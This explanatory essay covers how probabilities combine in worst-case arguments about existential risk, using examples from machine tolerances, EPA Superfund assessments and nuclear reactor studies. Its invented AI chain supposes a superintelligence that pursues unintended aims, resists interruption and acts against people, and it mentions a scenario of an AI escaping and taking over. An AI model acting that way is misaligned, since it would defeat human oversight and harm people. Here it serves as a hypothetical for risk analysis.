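# Stacking worst-case assumptions in arguments about existential risk

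## What a worst-case chain claims, and how its probabilities combine

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Bales (2025) repeats two of the philosopher Toby Ord's examples of such a loss: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. There is no track record of such events from which to calculate a frequency, so people who want to know how likely one is argue from premises about what some technology could do and what would stop it. A worst-case chain is an argument of this kind in which every premise takes the most dangerous value that its author thinks possible.

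Here is a short, made-up one:

1. A developer builds an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Neither physical limits nor a shortage of money, hardware or access slows the system down much.
3. The system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and acts against people who get in its way.
4. People notice too late or fail to stop it, and humanity never recovers.

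Writers on AI call the system in line 1 a superintelligence, and they call a system misaligned if it has unintended aims. Line 1 is a capability premise, about how much the threatening agent or process can do. Lines 2 and 4 are constraint premises, about what would slow, limit or stop it, including physics and human response. Line 3 is about behaviour and doesn't require the machine to hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system with a fixed objective may do worse at achieving it if people interrupt, and that this alone could favour resistance.

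Someone who presents these four lines might mean that the catastrophe is possible, that its probability is at most some figure, or that its probability is about some figure. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Possibility is the easiest of them to establish, but it still requires that all four lines can be true together. Picking the worst value for each line separately doesn't guarantee that. For example, the most capable system conceivable might need a data centre the size of a town, while the hardest system to contain might be one that can copy itself onto ordinary office computers. Each is a worst case on its own line, but there may be no system that is both.

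To say that a risk is "at most" some value is to claim that the value is an upper bound, which the true risk does not exceed. Risk analysts usually get an upper bound by making conservative assumptions, which means choosing values so that any error overstates the danger. Ferson and Long (1995) also require that a conservative analysis not report a narrower range of uncertainty than the data justify.

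"About" indicates a best estimate, which can mean either the median, a figure as likely to be too high as too low, or the average over everything one is unsure of. The two can be far apart, as an example below shows. For the probability of a single event, the average is the one to use, because an event's probability is its average chance over the possible states of the world.

The common mistake is to argue that an outcome is possible and then act as if one had estimated its probability. Sienicki and Sienicki, who don't estimate the probability of extinction in their own analysis, think exploratory scenarios are useful as long as nobody presents them as forecasts. They also insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole pathway.

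### Why the later figures must be conditional

A worst-case chain is a conjunction, which needs every listed condition to hold, whereas a disjunction needs only one. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) use an explosion as an example of a conjunction, since fuel vapour has to fill a closed space and a spark has to occur there. Their example of a disjunction is a set of redundant safety systems, where only one has to work to avert the harm. The harm itself is a conjunction, since it occurs only if every safety system fails.

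To combine the probabilities of a conjunction one needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B is true if A is, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiply both sides by P(A) to get P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Do the same again with a further condition C and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

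A fourth premise adds a factor P(D | A and B and C), and so on. The rule is exact and needs no assumption about how the premises are related. What it does need is for whoever supplies the numbers to suppose, at each step, that everything earlier in the chain has already happened. (People are often bad at this.)

Unconditional probabilities can't replace conditional ones in this calculation. If you draw four cards from a shuffled pack, each card considered alone has a 1 in 13 chance of being an ace, and multiplying those four chances gives 1 in 28,561 for four aces. But each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack, so the correct product is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities overstates the chance by a factor of more than nine.

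In arguments about disasters, multiplying the separate probabilities more often gives a result that is too low than one that is too high. Ferson and colleagues discuss common causes, which are single events or conditions that make several safeguards fail together, such as a fire, a flood, a contaminant or a shared manufacturing history. If one fire can disable every component that has to fail, the probability of disaster is roughly the probability of the fire, however small the product of the separate failure rates. In the made-up chain, great capability is the common cause. People might be unlikely to fail to stop a typical misaligned AI system, but failure is presumably a good deal more likely with a superintelligence that nothing slows down. The higher probability is the correct one to use in the chain rule.

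The rule also exposes unstated premises. Line 4 above combines two conditions, that the response fails and that humanity never recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki separate them by multiplying the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability of a permanent loss given that catastrophe. Showing that something could kill a great many people does not establish how likely the loss is to be permanent.

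Speakers often seem to leave premises unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, reconstructs the reasoning behind each speaker's conclusions and finds at least one unspoken premise in 76% of cases. Leaving a premise out in effect gives it a probability of 100%. In the same study, pessimistic conclusions rest on 5.85 premises on average, more than optimistic or neutral ones. This count alone doesn't show that the pessimistic conclusions are less probable, because the effect of an extra premise depends on the structure of the argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for engineered systems, distinguishes conjunctive arguments from those in which several sources independently support the same claim. Adding a premise to a conjunctive argument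 lowers the probability of its conclusion, because there is one more probability to multiply, while adding independent support raises it.

### Six premises at 90%

Suppose an argument has six premises, each 90% probable on its own. If they are independent, learning that some are true doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Every conditional probability in the chain is then also 90%, and the probability that all six premises are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

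Now suppose nobody knows how the six premises are related. Each has a 10% probability of being false. The conjunction is false if at least one premise is false, which is most likely when no two premises are ever false together. The probability is then 6 × 10% = 60%, so the conjunction has a probability of at least 40%. The conjunction can't be more probable than any single premise, so its probability is at most 90%. It reaches 90% when the premises are always either all true or all false.

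The same reasoning works for any n premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n premises) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The left side is 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative. The two sides are the Boole–Fréchet limits, named after George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. Salako (2025) notes in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that these are the tightest limits possible for anyone who knows only the separate probabilities, because some pattern of dependence between the premises attains each one. Narrowing the range therefore requires knowing something about how the premises are connected.

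How much the connections matter depends a lot on the starting figure.

| Each of six premises | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |

If six claims each have an 80% probability, the lower limit on the probability that all six are true is zero. They can each be likely and still be impossible together, as with the town-sized data centre.

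Usually one knows a little about how the premises are connected, and that narrows the range. Ferson and colleagues show that if two events can only make each other more likely, the probability of both is at least the product of their individual probabilities. The same holds for the longer chain: if each premise is at least 90% probable given the ones before it, the conjunction lies between 53% and 90%. If the premises make each other less likely, so that each is at most 90% probable given the earlier ones, the conjunction lies between 40% and 53%.

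Showing that every pair of premises is independent is not enough to justify the 53%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) covers events that are independent two at a time but not necessarily as a group. Take six such premises at 90% each. If the first is true, each of the other five still has a probability of 90%, so by the formula above all five hold with a probability of at least 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 50%. All six therefore hold with a probability of at least 0.9 × 50% = 45%. Any two of them hold together with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so all six hold with a probability of at most 81%.

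Dependence matters most when the separate probabilities are tiny, as the failure probabilities of good safeguards are. Ferson and colleagues take three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The probability that all three happen can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001. If the events are independent, it is 0.000000006, more than 160,000 times smaller than the upper limit. Anyone who multiplies these failure rates for three safeguards and reports six in a billion is relying almost entirely on the claim that the safeguards have no common cause of failure.

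### The price of assuming great capability

Conditional and unconditional figures differ most for the capability premise, because nearly everything later in the chain depends on it. Assuming the greatest possible capability makes that premise less probable, since most of the ways the technology might turn out fall short of the maximum, but it makes the later premises more probable, since a more capable system is harder to slow down and harder to stop. The product must include the low probability of the maximum exactly once.

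To keep the account straight, divide the future into capability levels that don't overlap and leave nothing out, and add up:

P(catastrophe) = sum over all levels of P(level) × P(catastrophe | level)

Suppose the levels describe the most capable AI system that anyone builds this century. The numbers below are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

| Most capable system | Probability of the level | Probability of catastrophe given the level | Contribution |
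|---|---|---|---|
| Equals skilled people at many tasks | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Equals the best human organisations | 30% | 2% | 0.60% |
| Superintelligence | 10% | 35% | 3.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.16% |

An author who assumes a superintelligence, reasons carefully from there and reports a 35% chance of catastrophe has not accounted for the probability of that assumption. The figure is right for the bottom row, which takes the superintelligence as given, but more than eight times too high for the overall chance of catastrophe, which readers thought they were getting.

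A critic can just as easily count the improbability of superintelligence twice. The critic might say that superintelligence has only a 10% chance, and then ask how probable it is that AI causes a catastrophe, with ordinary AI systems in mind. The answer to that question is the overall average, 4.16%, which already accounts for superintelligence being unlikely. Multiplying it by 10% gives 0.42%, but the superintelligence row contributes 3.5%.

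Replacing the extreme level with a typical one does not fix the problem. The median system in this table is in the top row, where the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. That is about one-fortieth of the average, because most of the risk comes from a level that will probably not occur. Running the chain from the median capability therefore does not give the average risk, even though both can be called best estimates.

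The table assumes that the probability of catastrophe rises from row to row. That assumption is a disputable claim about the world, not a result of the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, for instance by improving the evaluation of AI systems, so the net effect could go either way. If the defenders' tools improved as fast as the threat did, the probability of catastrophe in the bottom row might be close to that in the row above. Assuming maximal capability would then lower the first factor without raising the probability of catastrophe much. The rows for less capable systems may also deserve higher probabilities of catastrophe than the table gives them. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that capabilities sufficient for a catastrophe could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

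### One route, and values chosen to be too high

The made-up chain describes one route to catastrophe, in which a superintelligence turns against people. Suppose line 2 has a probability of 75% given a superintelligence, line 3 has a probability of 50% given lines 1 and 2, and line 4 has a probability of 80% given the first three lines. The product of these three probabilities is 30%. Multiplying that by the 10% probability of a superintelligence gives a 3% risk of catastrophe by this route.

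The total in the table was 4.16%, and the missing 1.16 percentage points come from the two lower levels (0.66) and from other failures at the highest level (0.5), such as people deliberately misusing a system that does what they tell it. A correct figure for one route is therefore a lower bound on the total risk. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, complains that most discussion has followed a single story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. If that story is only one of several, refuting it removes only its contribution to the total risk.

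There are several ways to list the other routes to existential catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides human extinction involving AI into five pathways, one in which nobody intends it and four in which states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend it. Survival requires avoiding all five. A scenario can fit more than one pathway, so the paper suggests filing each scenario under the earliest one that fits, which allows the probabilities to be added without double counting. Sienicki and Sienicki instead add two terms, the risk that runs through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the risk of permanent loss without one, for example if people gradually hand over authority that they can never take back. They also warn against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single formula for all AI risk. A product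 is zero if any factor is zero, but a person can do serious harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each style from the debate about AI. Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions, while Nate Soares models it as requiring any one of several. The entry calls both models simplifications. A disaster might happen if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ does, and most real disasters presumably have a mixed structure like this.

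Leaving out other routes makes a chain's figure too low as an estimate of the total risk, while using conservative values raises it. Suppose someone building the chain is unsure of all four numbers and, to be safe, uses the highest that anyone could defend: 20%, 90%, 80% and 95%. The product is about 14%, which is an upper bound on the risk from that route. The true figure was 3%.

Even that holds only if the four values are upper bounds on conditional probabilities. Upper bounds on the separate probabilities don't multiply into an upper bound on the conjunction. Suppose two alarms each fail at most 10% of the time. If they share a power supply, both could fail together 10% of the time, even though multiplying the two limits gives 1%. Without conditional figures, the only safe upper bound on the conjunction is the smallest of the separate bounds.

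The 14% is an upper bound on the risk from only one route, so the total risk could be higher or lower. In the invented example the total is 4.16%, but if the other routes together carried a risk of 20%, the total would exceed 14% despite the worst-case assumptions. To bound the total risk from above, we also need an upper bound for every other route. We can then add the bounds, because the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe is never more than the sum of the routes' probabilities. It is hard to be confident that the list of routes is complete for a technology that nobody has built yet.

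The 14% is not a lower bound on the total risk either, because a single route's probability gives a lower bound only if its values are not inflated. To get one, the author would have to recalculate the chain with values chosen to be too low, each still conditional on the lines before it. With 5% for the superintelligence and then 60%, 30% and 60%, the product is 0.54%. Anyone who accepts those four numbers as minimums has to accept a total risk of at least half a percent, whatever they think of the other routes.

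## Machine parts and polluted sites: setting every factor at its limit

Nobody can check whether 14% is a sensible upper bound, because the numbers are invented. Mechanical engineers and pollution regulators also sometimes set every factor at its limit, but they can compare the result with measurements.

Ten metal spacers sit end to end on a shaft. Each should be 20 mm long, with an allowed error of up to 0.1 mm either way. If all ten are off by the full 0.1 mm in the same direction, the row is off by 1.0 mm. The worst-case tolerance of the row is therefore ±1.0 mm, and no set of spacers that passes inspection can exceed it.

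In practice some spacers come out long and others short, so the errors partly cancel. The usual measure of how widely an error varies is its standard deviation, σ, and the square of σ is the variance. When errors are independent, their variances add. Ten spacers with the same σ therefore make a row with a variance of 10σ² and a standard deviation of √10 × σ, or about 3.16σ. Since the row varies only 3.16 times as much as one spacer, designers give it 3.16 times the tolerance of one spacer, which is ±0.32 mm. For parts with different tolerances the formula is

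T = √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

and engineers call it the root-sum-square method.

The share of rows within ±0.32 mm depends on how the lengths vary. If they follow a bell curve centred on 20 mm, with the limits three standard deviations out, about 1 row in 370 falls outside. An error of 1.0 mm would be nine and a half standard deviations out, which will never happen by chance in any factory. But if every length between the limits is equally likely, the standard deviation is larger and about 8% of rows fall outside ±0.32 mm. Designers accept some misfits because precision costs money. To hold the row to ±0.32 mm by the worst-case method, they would have to hold each spacer to ±0.032 mm.

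Engineers still use the worst-case sum when no misfit is acceptable, for example if a jammed part would disable a brake. With only two parts, the root-sum-square method offers little gain, since it gives ±0.14 mm instead of ±0.20 mm. The worst-case sum is also safer when the parts may share an error, which the root-sum-square figure ignores. If a worn tool makes every spacer 0.05 mm too long, a row of ten is 0.5 mm too long, although each spacer passes inspection.

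### Loads that rarely peak together

Structural engineers used to estimate the load on a bridge or dam cautiously and then design for two or three times as much, without knowing the finished structure's probability of failure. Committees that write modern building codes give more attention to which loads occur together. In the 2016 edition of ASCE 7, the American standard for design loads, one check on a roof multiplies the snow load by 1.6 and adds half the design wind. Another uses the full design wind but multiplies the snow load by only 0.5. The roof has to pass both checks. Both also include 1.2 times the building's own weight, because that load is always there.

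Nobody designs for both extremes at once because they are unlikely to coincide, as a rough calculation shows. If the heaviest snow in 50 years lies on a roof for one week, and the strongest wind in 50 years is equally likely in any week, the chance that they coincide in a given year is 1/50 × 1/2,600, or 1 in 130,000. If such winds blow only in the 13 weeks of winter, the chance is 1 in 32,500. It is higher still if the same storms bring both the snow and the wind. The "ordinary" value for the wind must therefore be typical of times when the snow is deep.

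### Multiplying the factors at a Superfund site

Superfund is the programme under which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up hazardous waste sites. EPA generally acts if the estimated risk of cancer from a site is greater than 1 in 10,000, according to Hembra (1993), in *Risk Assessment Process and Issues*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee from the audit office of Congress. For someone who drinks contaminated groundwater, the estimate is a product:

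risk = concentration × (litres per day × days per year × years) ÷ (body weight × days in a lifetime) × potency

The potency is the added lifetime risk of cancer per unit of daily dose. Assessors use EPA's default values for the exposure factors when they lack better information: 2 litres a day, 350 days a year, 30 years, a body weight of 70 kg and a lifetime of 70 years.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the reasoning about spacers also applies here. Risk analysts often describe an uncertain factor with a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The factor has only a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale.

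If we multiply k independent lognormal factors, each set at its 95th percentile and each with a logarithm whose standard deviation is σ, the logarithm of the result is k × 1.645σ above the median of the product's logarithm. But the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √k × σ, for the same reason that the row of spacers varied by √10 × σ. The result is therefore 1.645 × √k standard deviations above the median, whatever the value of σ.

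How far the result overshoots does depend on σ. The last two columns show the ratio of the result to the product's own 95th percentile. In the "narrow" column, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.6 times its median (σ = 0.3), and in the "wide" column it is 5.2 times its median (σ = 1).

| Factors at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance the estimate is too low | Overshoot, narrow | Overshoot, wide |
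|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | none | none |
| 2 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 2.7 | 27 |

An estimate at the 99.95th percentile might therefore be 27 times the intended value, or less than three times. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares the percentile and the ratio as measures and applies both to five published simulations. Caution compounds dramatically in some cases and less in others.

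Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, explains that the effect depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainty, and the starting percentile. For example, if one factor has σ = 1 and two others have σ = 0.1, setting all three at their 95th percentiles puts the product at only about the 97.5th, because the two less uncertain factors hardly affect it. This is apparently hard to judge without doing the calculation. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, finds that reasonable caution often becomes extreme faster than expert analysts sense.

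Some of EPA's critics miscalculated the chance that the product of five factors is too low. They reasoned that if each factor has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance for the product is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel points out in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that this counts only the cases in which all five are too low. The product can also be too low if one factor is far too low and the other four are slightly too high. For five equally variable lognormal factors, the correct chance is about 1 in 8,500.

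### What EPA's defaults do in practice

EPA's rules put only some factors at a high percentile. Hembra describes guidance that calls for average values for concentration and body weight, and high values for how long people live at the site and how much water they drink (though Hembra's office did not check whether EPA followed it). In a staff paper, EPA (2004) repeats earlier advice to set one or more of the most influential factors at or near their maximum and leave the rest at their averages. This is much like checking a roof under deep snow and ordinary wind.

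Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that the caution in EPA's default exposure factors compounds, so that cleanups protect people far more than EPA set out to. EPA had decided that cleanup should bring the cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal. They object to how EPA estimates risk, so someone who wants a stricter goal could still agree with them.

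Dawoud and Purucker (1996), in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, checked the exposure defaults against data by replacing each one with a distribution, mostly from published studies. In their data, for example, homeowners live in one place for an average of 11.4 years and adults drink an average of 1.26 litres of water a day. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every factor, combines the values, and repeats this many times.

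For a carcinogen in drinking water, the defaults gave an exposure 1.6 times the 95th percentile of the simulated exposures and 1.1 times the 97.5th. In the simulation's distributions, drinking 2 litres a day is at about the 88th percentile, 30 years of residence at about the 93rd, and 350 days of exposure a year at about the 94th. These three fairly high values gave a product near the 98th percentile. It was no higher because length of residence accounted for 77% of the variation.

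The result for adults who swallow contaminated soil looks far worse for EPA. With a chemical that does not cause cancer, the defaults gave an exposure four times as high as the highest in the entire simulation. EPA assumes that an adult swallows 100 mg of soil a day and that all of it comes from the site. Dawoud and Purucker allowed at most 50 mg, with at most half of it from the site. Each default is double their maximum, so together they make the exposure four times as high. Whether EPA is wrong here depends on whether anyone swallows more than 50 mg a day, which we can't learn from the simulation. For skin contact with the same kind of chemical in soil, the defaults only reached about the 92nd or 93rd percentile.

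These figures cover only exposure. Dawoud and Purucker held concentration and potency constant. Potency estimates usually come from experiments on rats and mice.

### Finkel's reply

Finkel mainly objects that the critics assume every default is cautious. EPA bases its potency figure on the most sensitive group of animals tested, but there are usually only four groups (male and female rats and mice), and humans may be more sensitive than any of them. EPA also assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose. Critics took this to be the most cautious plausible model, but for vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a straight line fitted to the highest doses gives a potency nine times lower than one fitted to low doses. This is because an enzyme turns the chemical into a potent carcinogen, and at high doses it converts a smaller share.

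Assessors also leave out some routes of exposure. People may take in more of a volatile chemical from the vapour in a hot shower than from drinking the water. The National Academies give the example of mercury from a smokestack, which may harm nearby residents more through the fish they catch than through the air they breathe. New data don't always lower an estimate. When EPA re-examined arsenic from a smelter in Tacoma, it cut its figure for the main stacks by a factor of four, but found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by a factor of about two. Since the leaks were close to the ground, where people breathe, the two corrections roughly balanced.

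Finkel concludes that a cautious value in one place may make up for an omission in another, and that removing the caution without repairing the omission can make the estimate worse. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to lower only the exposure factors. It is a weaker defence of any particular estimate, because nobody chose the cautious values to match the omissions, and they could correct for too much or too little.

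His remaining argument is about averages, which in a skewed distribution can lie far above the median and sometimes above the 95th percentile. EPA's staff paper has an example with 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the others contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but someone who wanders over the whole site is exposed to the average, which is 19.47 (the paper misprints it as 1.947).

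The same thing happens with uncertainty about a single quantity. Finkel considers three lognormal factors, each uncertain by a factor of 100 either way. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about 30 times the average of the product, so the critics are right that the stacked estimate is high. However, the average is about four times the product's 95th percentile, so a regulator who lowered the estimate to that percentile would set it well below the average risk.

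For independent factors, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. A stack of high values therefore exceeds the average result if the product of those values is greater than the product of the factors' averages. Each value above its factor's average raises the estimate relative to the average result, and each value below it lowers the estimate. If every chosen value is below its factor's average, each additional factor makes the estimate less cautious. The 95th percentile of a lognormal factor is below its average only when uncertainty is enormous, with the 95th percentile more than 200 times the median.

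EPA's exposure factors are much less uncertain than that. In Dawoud and Purucker's distributions, the default stay of 30 years is 2.6 times the average, and the default intake of 2 litres is 1.6 times the average. The other defaults exceed their averages by less, and together they all overstate the average exposure from drinking water by a factor of about five. Susceptibility to carcinogens may vary much more. Finkel tentatively estimates that 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible as the typical person, and 1% about 100 times. These people raise the average so much that a potency figure that is right for the typical person understates the population average by a factor of more than seven. If that is correct, ignoring differences in susceptibility more than offsets the overstated exposure.

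In a worst-case chain, the gap between average and median matters mostly when a premise is improbable. If someone's median estimate for a premise is 50%, the average can't be higher than 75%, since no probability exceeds 100%. But if the median is 1 in 1,000, the average can be ten or a hundred times as high.

### Should the estimate itself be cautious?

In 1994 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, split over how EPA should choose its defaults. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, one member argued that when scientists have competing theories, EPA should adopt the one that gives the highest risk among those that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. The member wanted EPA to move to a less cautious theory once scientists generally agree, on persuasive evidence, that the old default is no longer plausible.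 According to its opponents, the other camp wanted assessors to produce central estimates from the best available science and leave any margin of safety to the managers who make the decisions.

Industry critics had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated forecast of how long a taxi takes to reach the airport. The member replied that a sensible traveller does allow extra time, because arriving ten minutes early does much less harm than arriving ten minutes late. That is a good reason to leave early, but it doesn't affect how long the drive will take, and someone choosing between several roads needs a realistic time for each. Finkel, who sat on the committee, had already conceded a similar point about pollution. The same cautious default may leave one site's estimate with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another's with a 1 in 10 chance. A regulator who compares the two figures without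 knowing this may spend the money on the smaller risk.

The member's stronger argument against central estimates was that nobody can find the average risk without first looking at the high end. If the risk is either Y or zero, depending on which of two theories is right, the average is Y times the probability of the theory that gives Y. An assessor who drops that theory as too pessimistic gets the wrong average. A manager who then multiplies the central estimate by a safety factor cannot know whether the factor is large enough. In the invented table of AI capability levels, too, most of the risk came from the least probable level.

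EPA's own practice is a compromise. The agency says in the staff paper that it aims for the high end of the range, at about the 90th percentile or above, and usually gives managers a central figure as well. It considers its combinations of defaults reasonable, but admits that it can't determine where in the plausible range an estimate falls without a detailed uncertainty analysis. *About Risk Assessment*, EPA's general introduction to the subject, says that assessors use protective assumptions where information is lacking, particularly in the early stages, and may refine them as better data come in.

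### A crude upper bound first, and better data if it fails

EPA calls this a tiered approach. The assessor first estimates the risk from a few measurements and cautious defaults, which is quick and cheap. If even that estimate is below the level of concern, the assessor can stop. If it is above, the site fails the screen, and the assessor collects better data or does a more detailed analysis.

Suppose two sites have the same chemical in the groundwater, with a potency of 0.05 per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, a number chosen only for illustration. At the first site the water contains 0.01 mg per litre. EPA's defaults give a cancer risk of about 6 in a million, well under 1 in 10,000, so the assessor doesn't need to find out how much water the neighbours really drink. At the second site the water contains 0.2 mg per litre, and the defaults give 1.2 in 10,000, so the site narrowly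 fails. If the assessor replaces the defaults with the 95th percentile from Dawoud and Purucker's simulation, the estimate falls to 0.7 in 10,000, and the site passes. The defaults are meant to make the estimate high, so failing the first screen did not show that the water was dangerous.

A worst-case chain can work as a screen in the same way. If its product is negligible even with every value at its upper bound, the risk from that route is negligible. Physicists have used this argument to show that some experiments are safe. If the product is 14%, the route has failed the screen, which is a reason to look for better numbers, because the 14% is only an upper bound and not an estimate of the risk.

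The screen works only if the first figure is an upper bound, and Finkel's objections matter most on this point. Hembra describes a landfill in an Illinois state park where the assessors assumed that people used parts of the park that a survey found they seldom visited. The survey also found that some visitors regularly caught and ate fish from a pond on the site, which the assessors had not assumed.

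Better data may also fail to resolve the central disagreement. Hembra reports that at a metal-treating site in Michigan, EPA first assumed that people would one day live there and found a future risk, mainly from drinking the groundwater, although the groundwater was too shallow to be a source of drinking water. When EPA assumed industrial use instead, it found no significant risk. The choice between these two scenarios mattered more than any percentile. EPA settled on industrial use and decided that monitoring the groundwater and restricting the deeds would be enough, but the state objected.

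Staying with the crude bound also has drawbacks. In Britain, the Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* describes over-cautious safety cases as relatively common in the nuclear industry. One symptom is that a facility has a long list of shortfalls, while a similar or more hazardous facility elsewhere has been validly assessed and has few or none.

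## Nuclear reactors: from the maximum accident to the probable one

American officials also began their study of reactor accidents with a worst case. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Congress had asked for the report while preparing a law on who would pay for an accident.

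Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined a reactor that produces 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth as much as a large modern reactor. They put it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. In their worst case, the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment building both fail, and half of the radioactive fission products escape. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the result as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

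The AEC polled experts to find out how likely this was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the experts estimated about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that nobody "knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

An upper limit on the damage was useful to Congress, because an insurer has to plan for the largest loss. But opponents of nuclear power could also quote the estimate of 3,400 deaths, and Congress asked for an update in 1964. The new estimates were worse for the AEC, at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, simply because reactors had grown.

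The AEC then tried to calculate the probability of a major accident. One contractor, working from limited operating data, concluded that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates are consistent because the first is only an upper bound, but the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

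Engineers disagreed just as much about single systems. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, control rods move into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that scrams fail about once in 1,000 attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed less than once in 400 trillion. Multiplying the probabilities of five independent failures, each 1 in 1,000, gives a number of about that size. Epler had allowed for causes that make all the backups fail together, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany.

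### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. The study replaced the single maximum accident with 14 categories of radioactive release, nine for one type of reactor and five for the other, each with its own size and probability.

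Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) explains that an event tree starts from one mishap and traces its possible consequences forward. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces backward to everything that could cause it.

In a made-up example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The event tree then branches on whether the emergency cooling works and, if it fails and the core melts, on whether the containment building holds. The containment fails after one melt in ten.

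To find the probability that the emergency cooling fails, we need a fault tree. Two pumps draw water through the same valve, and either pump can cool the core alone. Cooling fails if the valve sticks or both pumps fail. The valve sticks once in 100,000 demands, and each pump fails once in 1,000. If the pumps are independent, they fail together once in a million demands, so cooling fails 11 times in a million, 10 of them because of the valve.

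Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that strike both, such as a flooded pump room, a bad batch of bearings or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call this share β. With p for the failure probability of one pump,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

which is about once in 10,000 demands. The pumps fail together a hundred times as often as the independent calculation suggests, and they have become a bigger problem than the valve.

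| Outcome per reactor-year | Independent pumps | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment holds | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Core melts, containment fails | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 90 million |

Adding a third identical pump would barely help, because the shared causes would still disable all three about once in 10,000 demands. If the pumps failed independently, they would all fail together only once in a billion demands. A pump of a different design, in another room and with its own power source, would help much more.

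The probability that the containment fails also has to be conditional on what has already gone wrong. If the pumps failed because the plant lost its electricity, the water sprays that protect the containment may have lost power too, in which case the one-in-ten figure is too low.

### What WASH-1400 found

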